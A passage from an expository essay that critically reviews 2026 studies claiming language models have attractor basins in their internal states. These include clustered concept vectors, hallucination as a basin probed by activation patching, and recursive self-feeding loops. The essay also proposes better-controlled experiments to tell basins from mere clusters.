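Their explanation is that the layers act like repeated applications of a contracting map, which brings any two points closer together. For each concept, they fitted a map x → Mx + t from the vectors at the start of the network to those in the cluster, and required M to be contracting. Such a map always has exactly one fixed point, which attracts every starting state, so the fitted map would have one whatever the data were.

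For example, suppose three one-dimensional states start at −1, 0 and 1 and end at 7, 10 and 13, three times as far apart. If we fit x → ax + b with a capped at 0.99, the best fit is a = 0.99 and b = 10. This map has an attractor at 1,000, although the real states moved apart and never came near it.

A good fit would not settle whether the model has such states either, because a map that ignores its input and always returns the cluster's average is also contracting and fits any tight cluster well. Chytas and Singh also fitted a separate map for each concept, so none of the maps has a boundary between concepts. In the real model, a single set of layers has to separate Python prompts from Java prompts.

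Their best evidence of convergence doesn't depend on the fitted map. The vectors for prompts about one concept are much closer together at the cluster's layer than at the start. A basin of attraction would produce this, but so would layers that identified a prompt's subject and temporarily set the rest aside. A vector at an attractor should stay there, but these vectors have to separate again before the last layer because the model has to answer different questions about Tolkien's world with different words. The cluster therefore looks more like a place they pass through than an attractor.

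The clusters also contain smaller clusters. Python programs split into two groups by style, and arithmetic problems split by number of digits, then by operation, then by the number added or subtracted. Chytas and Singh interpret this nesting as a fractal attractor, but ordinary similarity between prompts would also produce nested clusters.

Chytas and Singh rely most on interventions. They estimated the average vector for each of four programming languages from 100 solved exercises. Adding the target language's vector at layer 19 made the model translate code without being told to. Subtracting a "toxicity" vector at layer 16 lowered a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7, but it also lowered the text's overlap with the reference wording from 73 to 61.

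These experiments show that later layers use the vectors, which is more than many studies of attractors establish. But the toxicity method subtracts its vector at every token. If toxicity were a basin, one push across the boundary should be enough, and pushes that fell short should have no lasting effect. Chytas and Singh did not report whether the new behaviour continues once the pushing stops. They describe attractors as a "meaningful (or at worst, plausible) explanation", and the evidence roughly supports the weaker description, "plausible".

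### Hallucination as a basin

A language model hallucinates when it states something false in fluent, confident text. It often then makes more false statements, so several researchers have described hallucination as a basin that the model falls into during generation.

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were right and at least two were wrong. Asked for the capital of Myanmar, for example, the model sometimes wrote Naypyidaw and sometimes Yangon. Akarlar then used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run into another, to replace the latest token's vector at the second generation step of a correct run with the one from a hallucinated run, or the reverse, and let the model continue.

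Copying from a hallucinated run made a correct answer wrong in up to 87.5% of trials, while copying from a correct run fixed a wrong answer in at most 33.3%. Averaged over the 28 layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%. Akarlar concludes that the basin for hallucination is easy to enter and hard to leave.

The comparison lacks an important control for corruption, such as copying from one correct run into another. Akarlar reports controls only for correction, where resampling the prompt gave a right answer 10.4% of the time and copying from a correct run of a different prompt gave one 12.5% of the time. Since almost 90% of resampled answers on these prompts were not correct, anything that disrupts a run and lets it continue could lead mostly to wrong answers, whether or not those answers form a basin.

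Each layer and direction also had only 24 trials. In the paper's separate sweeps, single-step correction at layer 20 succeeded in three, five and seven trials (12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2%). For corruption at the same layer and step, one sweep gives 87.5% and another 58.3%. Akarlar found that patching four steps in a row raised the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3%, and took this as a sign that a run needs sustained pressure to escape. Much of that rise could be chance, given how much the single-step correction rates vary. Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per condition.

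It is also hard to tell whether the claimed state outlasts its input, as an attractor state should. Once the model has written "Yangon", the word stays in the text and the model reads it again at every step, which alone can make a hallucination persist. Akarlar acknowledges that the first differing token changes the input to every later step.

His strongest evidence for a restoring force is a preliminary experiment. He removed a direction associated with hallucination from the residual stream, and the signal returned within two or three steps. A basin of attraction would produce this recovery, but so would attention to the text already in the context.

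Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, define a basin as a ball around an average vector, and require that vectors entering it stay inside. They prove that vectors are trapped if each layer brings them closer to the centre of the ball. The proof assumes this contraction, which requires normalisation to outweigh the effects of attention and the feed-forward network. Jaca and colleagues found that both attention and the feed-forward network can amplify differences at every layer of the model they studied, so the assumption may not hold.

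Cherukuri and Varshney looked for basins in real models by testing how well distance from the average vectors separates correct from hallucinated answers. The table gives their scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A dash means they reported no result.

| Task | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions (MuSiQue) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | – | – |
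| Factual questions (HaluEval) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Summaries (HaluEval) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.51 | – | – |

The perfect score for Llama 1B on multi-step questions comes from the first layer, before activations could have settled into a basin. It probably reflects a difference in wording between the correct and hallucinated examples. On factual questions, separation is nearly perfect in the smallest Llama model and close to chance in the largest, while on misconceptions the order is reversed. Cherukuri and Varshney conclude that basins depend on the task. Moving vectors towards the hallucination centre made hallucination more likely, so the direction affects behaviour, but, as with the toxicity vector, this effect doesn't require a basin.

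### When a model reads its own output

Basins are easier to test in text than in internal vectors. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed the output of GPT-4o mini back to it for 30 rounds, inserted text partway through and sorted the results into clusters. When the inserted text was written to fit the conversation, about 40 tokens were enough for half the runs to end in a different cluster from matching runs with no inserted text.

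But two undisturbed runs of the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, and inserting 400 tokens, the largest dose in this series, raised that rate by only 32 percentage points. Many of the runs that left their original cluster later returned to it. When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, at most about 36% of runs left their original cluster after the insertion and were still outside it at the end. When the loop kept the full history, that share passed 50% with insertions of about 400 tokens and reached 75–80% by 1,500.

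The difference between the two memory settings suggests that the returns, which look like the recovery of an attractor, have a simpler explanation. With the shorter memory, the inserted text had usually dropped out before the end, so the model could no longer react to it. Kaplanski's analysis also imposed the clusters on the text, so their boundaries may not exist in the dynamics.

A clearer case is a model that repeatedly paraphrases its own last output and sees nothing else. Chytas and Singh cite work by Zhilin Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that the text falls into a cycle between two versions. The text is the state and the update rule stays the same, so if different starting texts reach the same cycle, that cycle is an attractor in the ordinary sense. However, it is a property of the loop the researchers built, not of how the model processes a single prompt.

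### Telling a basin from a cluster

True basins would help researchers interpret models. When Janiak and colleagues moved from one prompt's vector to another's, they usually crossed one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of individual units switched between positive and negative. If the regions between such boundaries are what matter, researchers could describe a model far more briefly than by listing its units' responses. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that researchers could find a model's features without labelled examples by measuring which directions break a plateau most easily. If hallucination were a basin, a monitor could warn when a model was near the edge, where a small correction would still work.

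An experiment on the layers could start with one of Chytas and Singh's clusters. Researchers would take a prompt about Python and, a few layers before the cluster forms, push the last token's vector by different amounts in many directions, including towards the Java cluster. At each later layer, they would measure the distance between the pushed vector and the one from the undisturbed run, then divide it by the distance between typical Python and Java vectors at that layer to correct for growth in the residual stream.

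In a basin, this ratio should fall towards zero for every push below some critical size, and larger pushes towards Java should end in the Java cluster. In a mere cluster, the ratio should stay roughly proportional to the size of the push. The experimenter should then repeat the test with the keys and values of the earlier tokens replaced by those of a neutral prompt. If the vector still returns to the Python cluster, the context isn't pulling it back.

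To test hallucination, the experimenter could let the model write "Yangon" and then replace that word and its stored keys and values with a neutral placeholder. A model in a basin should continue describing Yangon. If it returns to the correct answer instead, the written word was sustaining the error. Patching between two correct runs would provide the control that Akarlar's comparison lacks, and Kaplanski's undisturbed twin runs show how to account for random sampling.

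Larger models also need testing. The largest model in these studies of internal states has 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026, and the trends with size conflict. The boundaries that Janiak and colleagues found became sharper with size, which would favour discrete states in larger models, but the separation that Cherukuri and Varshney found on factual questions almost disappeared between 3 and 8 billion parameters.
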